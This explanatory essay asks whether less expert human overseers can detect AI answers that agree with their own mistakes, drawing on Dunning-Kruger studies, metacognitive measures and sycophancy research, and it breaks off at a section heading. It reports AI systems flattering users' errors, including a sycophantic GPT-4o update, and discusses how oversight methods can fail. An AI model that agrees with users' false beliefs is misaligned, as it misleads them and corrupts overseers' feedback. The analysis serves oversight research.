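# Whether less expert overseers can detect AI behaviour that flatters their mistakes

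## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements of their answers. An overseer is a person, or sometimes a weaker AI model, whose judgement of an AI's output helps to train, check or approve the AI. Overseers often know less about a subject than the model they are judging, and sometimes the model repeats a mistake that the overseer already believes. To catch it, the overseer has to spot an error that they would have made themselves. Psychologists have studied for over a century how well people notice their own errors, and their findings bear on what a model learns from non-experts' ratings and whether weak judges can supervise strong AI systems.

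Suppose a student is debugging a program that trains a random forest, a machine-learning model made of many decision trees, to identify people with high incomes. The forest overfits, meaning that it has learned the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) planted this fault in a script for student volunteers in *Invisible Saboteurs*, and the volunteers could detect it from the scores on their screens. The forest scored 0.78 on its training data but 0.13 on fresh data, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the high earners and not mislabelling others. Limiting how deep the trees grow would fix this. But the student in our example thinks the forest is underfitting, meaning that it is too simple to capture the pattern, and asks an assistant how to fix that. (Bo and colleagues list "how to fix underfitting?" as an example of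 a misconceived question.) The assistant agrees with the diagnosis and supplies code for a more complex forest. The student gets a fluent answer and presses thumbs-up.

That click may help to shape a later version of the assistant. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then adjust it, which they call post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), quoted by Willison, says that post-training starts with fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans". Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, and user approval is one of the things that developers reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported. According to OpenAI's post, the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic,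 and the company began to withdraw it three days after launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good user evaluations in trials persuaded the company to launch it.

As models take on harder problems, the gap between them and their overseers grows. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human feedback may then become unreliable or too costly to obtain. In their main experiment, people without the relevant expertise judged a model's answers to questions about surgery and contract law. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI. In one such method, debate, two AI instances argue opposite sides before the judge. Researchers often compare these methods with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. Recchia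 and colleagues single out two human biases that could undermine the judge. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing belief. When a machine tells people something they don't believe, automation bias inclines them to accept it and confirmation bias inclines them to reject it. When it agrees with them, as it did with the student, both biases incline them to accept its answer.

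### Why the shared error is the hard case

An overseer may be right or wrong about a question, and the AI may agree or disagree with them. That gives four combinations.

| | The AI agrees | The AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer is right** | Both are right. There is no error to catch. | The AI is wrong. The conflict alerts the overseer, who may stand firm or give way. |
| **The overseer is wrong** | Shared error: both give the same wrong answer, and no conflict alerts the overseer. | The AI is right, or wrong in some other way. The conflict gives the overseer a reason to think again. |

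Disagreement is useful even to an overseer who cannot tell which side is right, because it shows that at least one side is wrong. The overseer can then look the matter up, ask a colleague, or run the code, though they may do none of these. One of Bo and colleagues' students was sure that the forest could not be overfitting, dismissed a chatbot's correct warning that it was, and later marked the chatbot down for reliability. But that student at least knew there was a disagreement to settle. When the AI shares the overseer's error, the overseer has no warning except their own doubt.

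The obvious measure of success is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, but it can hide a failure to catch errors that the overseer shares with the AI. Suppose an overseer rejects every output that conflicts with their own opinion and accepts everything else. They will catch every error the AI makes on questions they would answer correctly, but none of the errors they share with it. If shared errors are rare in a test, the overall catch rate will still be high. Only a separate catch rate for shared errors would reveal the problem.

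### Noticing an error, noticing flattery, disliking a tone

Someone reading over the student's shoulder might see that the advice is wrong, see that the assistant is just going along with the student, or find its manner cloying. Discussions of sycophancy tend not to distinguish these reactions, but only a reader who sees that the advice is wrong has caught the error.

The reactions can easily occur separately. Someone who knows random forests can reject the code without thinking about flattery. People can also know that chatbots flatter and still believe that this one is correct this time, because it has said what they take to be true. And a gushing reply may contain a correct answer. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study said that false information is easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field", but admitted being unable to do it in the task at hand.

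Tone is a poor substitute for knowledge when judging whether a model is being sycophantic. Some of the students treated an upbeat, agreeable manner as a sign of unreliability, and one said that agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt". Two others found friendliness encouraging. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire on how sycophantic people find a chatbot, separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and users do not dislike all of these equally. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes whether a model adopts the user's position (agreement) from how favourably it evaluates that position or its author (praise). Agreement and praise are also separable inside models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) altered models' internal activations and could raise the rate of agreement with false claims while barely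 changing the rate of praise, and the reverse. A developer could therefore train a model to stop gushing without reducing its agreement with false beliefs, which would leave overseers who had learned to distrust gushing without that warning sign.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Their review of 70 papers found that the most studied kind, with 44 papers, was open capitulation to a user's factual or logical errors. Few of these papers help answer whether an overseer would notice such behaviour. A benchmark can show that a model gives in to its users without testing whether any of them would notice, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise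 research on sycophancy for not evaluating human perception.

### Sycophantic agreement and coincidence

Sycophantic agreement means that an AI endorses a view because the user holds it, when it would have answered otherwise had the user not held it. Part of this definition concerns an answer that the AI never gave. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, make the point explicitly: they define sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, and agreement by itself does not count. To measure it they put each question to a model twice, once with the user's opinion and once with the opinion neutralised. A model assigns each possible answer a raw score (a logit) before choosing. Let *s* be the score of the answer that agrees with the user minus the score of the answer that does not. The push exerted by the belief is then

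Δ = *s*(with the belief) − *s*(without the belief).

Suppose the student's assistant scores "underfitting" two points below "overfitting" when asked neutrally, and one point above it after the student offers a diagnosis. Then *s* goes from −2 to +1, Δ is 3, and the student's opinion has flipped the answer. If *s* had been +1 both times, Δ would be zero and the assistant's agreement would not be due to the student's opinion.

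The student sees only the answer that follows the diagnosis, and that answer reads the same in both stories. Close reading does not help much. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to go along with users out of warmth, to win favour, or to avoid conflict. These modes could be told apart perfectly from the model's internal activations, but an automated judge given only the text was 57.8% accurate. The student has a different task, telling sycophancy from honest agreement, so the figure does not apply to it, but the result does suggest that a model's text reveals little about why it agrees.

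For a second answer to compare with the first, the student could open a fresh conversation, paste in the scores and ask what is wrong without suggesting anything. This test suits questions with a definite answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that when people tell a chatbot about their opinions or experiences, even its first reply is a response to what they said, so there is no uninfluenced answer for comparison.

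One objection to the counterfactual definition is that some changes of answer are sensible. If a user reports an error message, for example, a good adviser takes it into account. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a change as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift reduces what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by weakening the answer's factual grounding or leaving out a correction. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues (2025) to count only the part of the shift that exceeds what a reasoner following the rules of probability would make on the same evidence. Both accounts classify the student's case the same way, because a mistaken diagnosis adds no new fact about the program.

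An overseer and an AI can also share an error without sycophancy. The student who rejected the overfitting warning reasoned that the forest used only six features. If that rule of thumb appears often enough in tutorials and forum posts, a model trained on them may repeat it to a user who has expressed no opinion. Δ is then zero, but the advice is just as bad. Sycophancy experiments commonly exclude such cases. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, built their main analysis on questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. This is sound for their purpose, but a sycophancy rate measured this way doesn't show how many errors people and models share without sycophancy. Asking the question again neutrally can expose sycophantic agreement, but the model will repeat a misconception it shares with the user.

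### Monitoring, calibration and resolution

When nothing external prompts doubt, the overseer has to rely on metacognitive monitoring, psychologists' term for judging whether one's own answers are right. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises the standard framework, which Nelson and Narens proposed in 1990. In this framework, one level of the mind does a task and another supervises it. Monitoring carries information about accuracy up to the supervising level, and control carries adjustments back down. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) made monitoring measurable by letting people answer questions and then decide which answers to volunteer or withhold. People who monitor well withhold more of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

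Accepting or rejecting an AI's output is the same kind of decision and needs the same two-sided test, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error without judging anything. Cacioli found the opposite policy in a similar test of 20 language models, where five kept at least 95% of their answers in nearly every domain, whether or not the answers were right.

People express their monitoring as confidence, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Resolution, also called metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Suppose Ruth and Karl give identical answers to ten questions, six right and four wrong, and each states the percentage chance that each answer is right.

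| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 |
| **Karl** | 90, 90, 90, 80, 80, 60 | 70, 60, 50, 30 | 70 |

Karl and Ruth are both ten points too confident on average. An acceptance threshold is the confidence an answer must reach before they accept it as correct. At a threshold of 75%, Karl rejects all four wrong answers and one right answer, while Ruth rejects all ten answers. At 65%, Karl still rejects three of the four wrong answers, while Ruth accepts all ten answers. No threshold lets Ruth reject the wrong answers and keep the right ones.

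Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out the arithmetic that separates the two qualities. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. This is the Brier score, lower being better, and it breaks down as

Brier score = *O* + *C* − *R*.

*O* depends only on the share of answers that are right, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both people. *C* is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of answers right at that level. *R* is resolution, the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. Ruth's score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0 = 0.25, and Karl's is 0.24 + 0.096 − 0.19 = 0.146. Judged by *C*, Ruth is better calibrated than Karl, although ten answers are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Telling her that people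 tend to be overconfident might lower her confidence from 70% to 60% and make her calibration perfect, but she still wouldn't know which four answers were wrong.

### The signal-detection picture

With hundreds of answers instead of ten, one could draw the same comparison as two curves, one for a person's confidence in their right answers and one for their confidence in their wrong answers. Each is roughly a hump. The humps overlap only a little in a person who monitors well and nearly coincide in one who monitors badly. The distance between the two peaks is called d′ (read "d-prime") and is measured in standard deviations (units of the humps' typical width). The term comes from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise. The acceptance threshold is a vertical line through the picture. The overseer accepts answers to the right of the line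 and rejects those to the left, so the catch rate is the portion of the wrong-answer hump on the left.

If the humps are bell curves of equal width and d′ is 1, a line midway between the peaks rejects 69% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. Moving the line down by half a standard deviation reduces the share of right answers rejected to 16%, but also reduces the share of wrong answers rejected to 50%. At a d′ of 2, the midway line rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. At a d′ of zero, the humps coincide, so any line rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate.

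To describe a person's resolution without choosing a line, researchers move the line from one end of the confidence scale to the other and plot the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The result is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and chance gives 0.5, which is Ruth's score. Karl's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and he scores 22.5 out of 24, an area of 0.94. Two equal bell curves with a d′ of 1 give 0.76. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that a general tendency to give high or low ratings does not affect the area. Fleming and Lau prefer the area to a d′ computed directly from confidence ratings, because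 the distributions of real ratings are seldom bell-shaped or equally wide. The percentages in the previous paragraph are therefore approximations.

Both numbers depend on skill. Someone who guesses at random on two-choice questions will be right half the time, but even perfect self-insight couldn't tell them which guesses were right. Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what the person's skill at the task allows. An efficiency of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the answer is lost when the person judges their confidence in it. Efficiency is the fairer measure of self-insight, but sensitivity matters more for oversight, because a novice with perfect metacognitive efficiency who knows almost nothing about the task still lets errors through.

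### The argument

The case for worrying about non-expert overseers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Judging an answer identical to one's own is monitoring one's own answer.
2. Less skilled people monitor their own answers less well.
3. Agreement raises confidence.
4. Therefore less expert overseers will miss most shared errors.

Premise 1 makes the two humps relevant to AI oversight. Under Premise 2, the humps are closer together for novices than for experts. Under Premise 3, both humps move to the right while the line stays in place, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. With a d′ of 1 and a line midway between the peaks, agreement that added half a standard deviation of confidence would cut the catch rate from 69% to 50%, even though the overseer's ability to tell right from wrong had not changed.

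Each premise has a weak point. Premise 1 fits best when the overseer sees only an answer. An AI's output often includes reasons, sources or code, and these can expose a mistake that introspection would miss. For example, the student might run the suggested code and find that the score on fresh data has not improved. Premise 2 nearly follows from arithmetic for people who are guessing, but is less obviously true of people who hold a definite misconception. It also differs from the popular claim that unskilled people overrate themselves because they lack insight. *Skill and self-knowledge* raises the possibility that they do lack insight but overrate themselves for some other reason. Premise 3 should depend on what overseers think of the AI, since agreement is no evidence if the system would have agreed with anything.

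The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. They imply only that novices catch fewer shared errors than experts do, and fewer than they would without the AI's agreement. The word "most" in the conclusion requires a catch rate below one half. Whether the rate is that low depends on how far apart the humps are for real non-experts, where they set their thresholds, and how much confidence an AI's agreement adds.

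## Whether less skilled people are worse at noticing mistakes

The best-known support for Premise 2 is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Popular accounts fail to distinguish the claim that these people think they did better than they did (overconfidence) from the claim that they have more trouble telling which of their answers are wrong (resolution). Resolution matters more for oversight, as the comparison of Ruth and Karl showed.

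### The original studies

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar, then asked them how well they had done. In the humour test, students rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th. The logic and grammar tests had definite right answers, so Kruger and Dunning could also compare students' estimates of their scores with their actual scores.

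| Test | Group | True percentile | Estimated percentile | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic** (45 students, 20 questions) | Bottom quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| **Grammar** (84 students, 20 questions) | Bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| **Card puzzles** (140 students, 10 questions) | Bottom quarter | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
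| | Top quarter | 90 | 79 | 10 | about 9 |

Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people carry a dual burden, because they lack the knowledge needed both to avoid mistakes and to recognise them. For example, people need the same rules of grammar to write a grammatical sentence as to see that a sentence is ungrammatical. Kruger and Dunning acknowledge limits to this explanation. A basketball coach may know what a good shot looks like without being able to make one, and people who have no idea how to begin a task, such as translating a Slovenian proverb, know that they can't do it. The dual burden falls on people who know enough to produce an answer that seems right to them, and only an overseer with an answer in mind can hold the same mistaken answer as an AI.

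### Grading other people's answers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter, and all of them came. Each student received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many of the 20 questions each classmate had answered correctly. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's scores, and the students knew this.

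For each student, Kruger and Dunning correlated the five grades with the five true scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the grades rose exactly in step with the scores, and zero would mean no linear relation. The average was .37 in the bottom quarter and .66 in the top quarter. Bottom-quarter students' grades were also further from the true scores, off by about 3.5 points per test compared with 1.8 for the top quarter.

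The students then looked at their own tests again and reassessed themselves. Those in the top group raised their estimated percentile. They had apparently assumed that their classmates found the test as easy as they did, and the grading corrected that impression. Those in the bottom group did not lower their estimates after seeing work better than their own, and if anything raised them slightly.

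This experiment most resembles an overseer's job of any in the paper, because the students judged answers that someone else had produced. But each correlation is based on only five tests, and the difference between the groups is barely statistically significant. The students also reported totals instead of marking individual questions, so we can't tell which errors they missed or whether they would have made the same ones. Using the correlations to estimate what share of errors they caught therefore requires further assumptions.

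### Grading from one's own answer key

Suppose a student grades classmates' answers by working out each question and ticking the answers that match their own. On one question the correct choice is B, but the student believes it is D. A classmate who chose B gets a cross for a right answer. A classmate who chose A correctly gets a cross, but for the wrong reason. A classmate who chose D gets a tick because the student shares the error.

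A student who grades tests against their own answers will miss every error they share with the test-taker, however skilled they are. The same is true of any overseer who accepts whatever matches their own opinion. A student who knows more will have fewer wrong answers, so shared errors will be rarer, but they still won't catch the ones that remain. A professor of linguistics with one mistaken belief about grammar would mark that mistake as correct in every test.

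To do better, the student has to doubt the key. If they are unsure of D, they can look up the rule or decline to mark the answer correct. When the student has only answers to go on, the proportion of shared errors they catch is the proportion of their own wrong answers that they doubt enough to reject. The argument therefore needs a premise about how well novices notice their own mistakes, as well as the fact that they know less.

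It also weakens the grading experiment as evidence for Premise 2. The bottom-quarter students had answered 46% of the questions correctly themselves, and the top-quarter students 82%. Even if neither group ever doubted its own answers, their correlations would differ, because the bottom quarter would be grading against much less accurate answers.

### Teaching people to see their mistakes

Kruger and Dunning's fourth study comes closer to testing monitoring, because the students judged each of their answers separately. Each puzzle showed four cards, for example A, 7, B and 4, and gave a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The students had to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. The answer in this example is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 7,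 but nothing behind the 7 could break the rule.

After the test, a randomly chosen half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules. The others did an unrelated task. All 140 then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. Among students from the bottom quarter, those with training correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers, and those without it correctly judged 3.5. The trained students cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

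Almost all the untrained students' answers were wrong, so 3.5 correct verdicts mean they caught roughly a third of their own errors. No person or AI had told them their answers were right.

Kruger and Dunning conclude that competence brings self-insight. But their training packet taught students how to solve the puzzles, not how to judge when to doubt themselves, and the students could then use what they had learned to check their old answers. They were like an overseer who no longer shares the error they are checking for.

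The study also can't measure resolution in the students who matter most, because a person's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they have no right answers. For this reason, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of people who practise with AI assistants, leaves out anyone whose answers were all right or all wrong when it calculates the area under the ROC curve. The students in the top quarter had perfect scores and judged 9.9 of their ten answers correctly, but a person with a perfect score can do that by accepting every answer as right. The bottom quarter's results show severe overconfidence on a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer.

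### The case that the effect is a statistical artefact

Critics soon argued that the pattern would appear even if skilled and unskilled people had equal insight. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the main objections and then replies to them. Krueger and Mueller (2002) attributed the pattern to regression to the mean. (Krueger is a critic of Kruger, not the same person.) A test score reflects luck as well as skill, so a group chosen for its low scores will contain many people who were unlucky. Their self-estimates don't reflect that bad luck, so they tend to be higher than their scores. The reverse happens in a group chosen for high scores.

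The problem goes beyond luck. Let *x* be a person's score and *y* their estimate of it, both put on a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Overestimation is *y* − *x*, and its correlation with the score is

corr(*y* − *x*, *x*) = −√((1 − *r*)/2).

If people's estimates have nothing to do with their scores, *r* is zero and this comes to −0.71. Even if *r* is 0.5, a respectable level of self-knowledge, it is −0.5. Low scorers will overestimate themselves more than high scorers unless estimates track scores perfectly. For example, in *Language Adaptation and Metacognition in Non-Native-English-Speaking STEM Teaching Assistants*, Hwang, Brennan and Kim (2020) subtracted teaching assistants' spoken English test scores from their confidence in their English. They found that the more overconfident assistants had lower scores,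 but the subtraction makes a relation like this almost inevitable.

Random data can make low scorers appear to overestimate themselves. In Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn't What You Think It Is*, a mathematician describes how he and his colleagues gave 1,154 fictional test-takers random scores and random self-assessments. The bottom quarter of scorers averaged the 12.5th percentile by definition, but their self-assessments averaged the 50th, an overestimate of 37.5 points.

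Most people also rate themselves above average, which raises every group's estimates, making the bottom quarter's error larger and the top quarter's smaller. Kruger and Dunning correctly argued that regression alone would produce errors of equal size at both ends. But in their logic test the average student guessed the 61st percentile. If every student had guessed exactly 61, the bottom quarter would have been 49 points too high and the top quarter 25 points too low. The actual errors were 50 and 18. Optimism and ignorance of one's rank therefore account for almost all of the bottom quarter's error.

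Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that the difficulty of a task can change whether the best or the worst performers misjudge themselves more. After an easy task, people of all skill levels thought they had beaten most others, so the poor performers were furthest from the truth. After a hard one they all thought they had done badly, and the best performers were the least accurate.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) proposed tests that don't subtract people's scores from their self-estimates. If less able people have less insight, the trend relating self-estimates to measured ability should be flatter at the low end, and their self-estimates should be more widely scattered around it than those of able people. They found neither pattern in 929 people who had rated their own intelligence and taken a reasoning test. A mathematician writing in Scientific American describes a science test on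 which students rated their answers to 25 questions as "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". Of the students in the bottom quarter, 16.5% significantly overestimated their scores, 3.9% underestimated them, and the rest were fairly accurate.

This last result is good evidence against the stereotype that unskilled people are deluded about their ability, but it is less relevant to catching errors. Most of the statistical critique concerns people's estimates of their total scores or ranks, and a person can estimate a total well without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Ruth, for example, gave each of her ten answers a 70% chance of being right, which implies a predicted score of seven. She scored six, so her estimate was close, even though she was as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones.

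### The replies, and a more direct measurement

Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included Kruger and Dunning, tried to remove the artefacts. They corrected for the unreliability of the tests, studied people in exams and debating tournaments they had entered for their own reasons, and offered incentives for accurate self-assessment. Poor performers still overestimated themselves. The incentives make it unlikely that they were knowingly exaggerating. But correcting for luck in the scores does not correct for vague and optimistic self-estimates, which are enough to produce the pattern.

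A better way to settle the matter is to work out what each explanation predicts in detail. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, modelled a test-taker who starts with a belief about their own ability, forms a verdict on each of their answers, and combines the two by the rules of probability. Let ε be the chance that a verdict is mistaken. If the test-taker has a chance *p* of answering correctly, the chance that they believe they did is

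(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

The expression adds the cases in which people are right and know it to those in which they are wrong and don't know it. When ε is zero, they always know whether they are right. When it is 0.5, their judgments of their own answers carry no information, so they rely on what they already believed about themselves. If ε is the same for everyone, the model still produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern, because a modestly optimistic prior belief raises low scorers' estimates. If ε is larger for low scorers, their estimates depend even less on how they did, and the line relating estimates to scores bends.

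The difference shows mainly among people with extreme scores, so Jansen and colleagues needed many participants. They repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar test with 3,515 people online and the logic test with 3,543. On both tests, the model in which low scorers misjudge their answers more often fitted better. Its best-fitting error rate, ε, fell from 0.45 for a score of zero to 0.35 for a perfect score in grammar, and from 0.50 to 0.35 in logic.

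The improvement in fit is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Letting ε vary with score reduced the model's squared error by only about 1.0% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, and a bend that slight would be easy to miss in a sample of 929. Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's estimates of their total scores and did not ask them to judge individual answers, so the values of ε are not observed rates of misjudgement. They also note that a change in how firmly people hold their prior beliefs gives similar curves.

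In *Skill and self-knowledge*, the psychologist Robert McIntosh and colleagues measured confidence answer by answer. They gave 151 students and graduates visual reasoning puzzles with two possible answers. They used 48 puzzles to establish each person's skill and another 90 to study their monitoring, so that luck on the first set could not distort the results on the second. Participants rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each of the 90 puzzles. The researchers then calculated how well these ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, in the same units as d′. People who did better on the puzzles also tended to score higher on this measure, with a correlation of .66.

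Less skilled people were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. However, metacognitive efficiency, or how well people used the information they had, showed no reliable relation to skill. Less skilled people were also less confident than skilled people, even after adjusting for their having fewer right answers.

Only the claim about resolution survives the critique, namely that less skilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Poor performers do overestimate their scores by more, but largely because their scores are low and their guesses are vague and rather optimistic. This gives no reason to think that they feel surer of themselves than skilled people do. Their low resolution also has a more ordinary cause than Kruger and Dunning supposed, which is that people who know less about a problem have less information with which to judge their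 answer.

### How sure experts are when they are wrong

One result from the puzzle study complicates the argument that low resolution leads to missed errors. When people answered wrongly, their average confidence was about the same at every level of skill, somewhat below 2.5 on the four-point scale. But more skilled people were much surer of their right answers. In signal-detection terms, the distribution of confidence for right answers moves further above the one for wrong answers as skill increases, while the one for wrong answers stays in place.

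A novice and an expert who use the same acceptance threshold may reject the same share of their own wrong answers. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the peak of the wrong-answer distribution, both reject 84% of their wrong answers. An expert with a d′ of 2 also accepts 84% of their right answers, while a novice with a d′ of 1 accepts only 50%. The novice can also accept 84% by lowering the threshold, but will then reject only 50% of their wrong answers. Because of their low resolution, novices have to either miss more errors or reject more right answers, and a rater who rejected half of all right answers would not be very useful. Whether novices catch fewer of their errors than experts depends on where they set the threshold.

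Expertise may not help people notice their own mistakes. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared how confident experts and non-experts were in their answers to questions about climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But they were as confident as the non-experts in their wrong answers, and sometimes more confident. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says in its summary that the experts could have been less overconfident just because they had more right answers to be confident about.

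Han and Dunning also report that experts and non-experts had similarly low resolution, which seems to contradict the puzzle study. Their measure may partly explain this. They used the *R* in the formula for the Brier score, and *R* can never exceed *O*, the term that depends only on the share of answers that are right. The maximum *R* is 0.24 for someone who gets 60% right, but 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right. An expert whose *R* is no higher than a novice's may therefore have reached a much larger share of their maximum. The finding about wrong answers doesn't have this problem, since it compares average confidence directly.

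ACSH's *'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'* suggests that exams reward people for correct answers without penalising wrong ones, so those who do well learn to give a plausible answer instead of admitting ignorance. However, OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a journal on decision-making in organisations, describes an analysis of 17 studies in which people who knew more about a topic were somewhat less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. Feeling like an expert made people more likely to make such claims. Neither source suggests that an expert who holds a misconception will be quick to doubt it. Replacing novice overseers with experts would reduce shared errors mainly because experts hold fewer misconceptions to begin with.

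### When most people are wrong

In the results so far, people have been less confident on average when wrong than when right, though not always by much. On some questions, this reverses. In research published from 2008 onward, Asher Koriat found that people are more confident in answers that more people would give. The majority is right on most questions, so confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy. But on questions that most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer tend to be more confident than those who give the right one. For example, in a group where most people believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, those who choose Sydney could be more confident than those who choose Canberra.

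Koriat's explanation is that people bring a few considerations to mind, choose the answer that most of them favour, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. People in the same culture draw on much the same considerations. Suppose that 70% of the considerations about a question favour the wrong answer, and that each person draws three at random. About 78% of people will answer wrongly, and for 44% of them all three considerations will agree. Among the 22% who answer correctly, all three will agree for only 12.5%. An overseer who accepted an answer only when all three agreed would therefore reject 56% of wrong answers and 87.5% of right ones. The area under the ROC curve for using confidence to identify right answers is 0.34, which is worse than guessing, and raising the acceptance threshold increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

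McIntosh and colleagues allow for such cases in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They expect low competence to go with high confidence when someone systematically follows a wrong rule rather than having only a hazy grasp of the problem. The students who chose A and 7 in the card puzzles may have been doing that. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, is another example. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a study of this test, people who gave more of the intuitive wrong answers were more overconfident. A defence of the effect in The Psychologist cites similar behaviour outside the laboratory. In a 2021 study by Lyons and colleagues, the people least able to tell fake news from real news were the most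 willing to trust false stories and pass them on.

Language models can pick up popular misconceptions in training, so the errors they share with people for reasons other than sycophancy should be especially common on the questions where Koriat's effect is strongest. People are surer of an answer when it comes from a rule of thumb, like the student's about forests with six features, than when they guess. Puzzle studies like McIntosh's probably overstate how well people would catch errors of this kind, because a hard visual puzzle mostly makes people uncertain without giving them a reason to be confidently wrong.

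### Self-assessment with an AI's help

Nearly all of this research concerns people working alone, but Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied people solving logical reasoning problems with and without a language model. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) treats their two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, as the most direct evidence on whether AI worsens the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the first experiment, people using the model scored about three points above an established norm for the test, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. The usual relation between skill and misjudgement was much weaker or absent when people used the model.

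Overestimation in these experiments was no longer a particular failing of the less skilled, but this doesn't show that the AI gave them better insight. A similar error at every skill level could mean that people's estimates kept pace with their scores, or that everyone submitted much the same work. Koch favours an explanation of the second kind, in which the model makes output more uniform and people judge themselves by the output, so even those with little skill see polished work and take it as a sign of their own ability.

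People do not always overestimate their performance after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised with or without an AI assistant and then predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group did slightly better than it had predicted. Resolution, measured by the area under the ROC curve, averaged 0.75 for people who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had practised with an ordinary assistant. This difference could easily be due to chance, but a modest effect would be hard to detect with only six questions per person.

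There is reason to expect less skilled people to be worse at noticing mistakes while they are using AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, and that this especially affects novices. In the puzzle study, less skilled people were appropriately unsure of themselves, and that uncertainty was their main protection against their own mistakes. An assistant that makes a hard problem feel easy could remove that uncertainty without changing what they know.

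## What agreement from an AI does to the overseer's confidence

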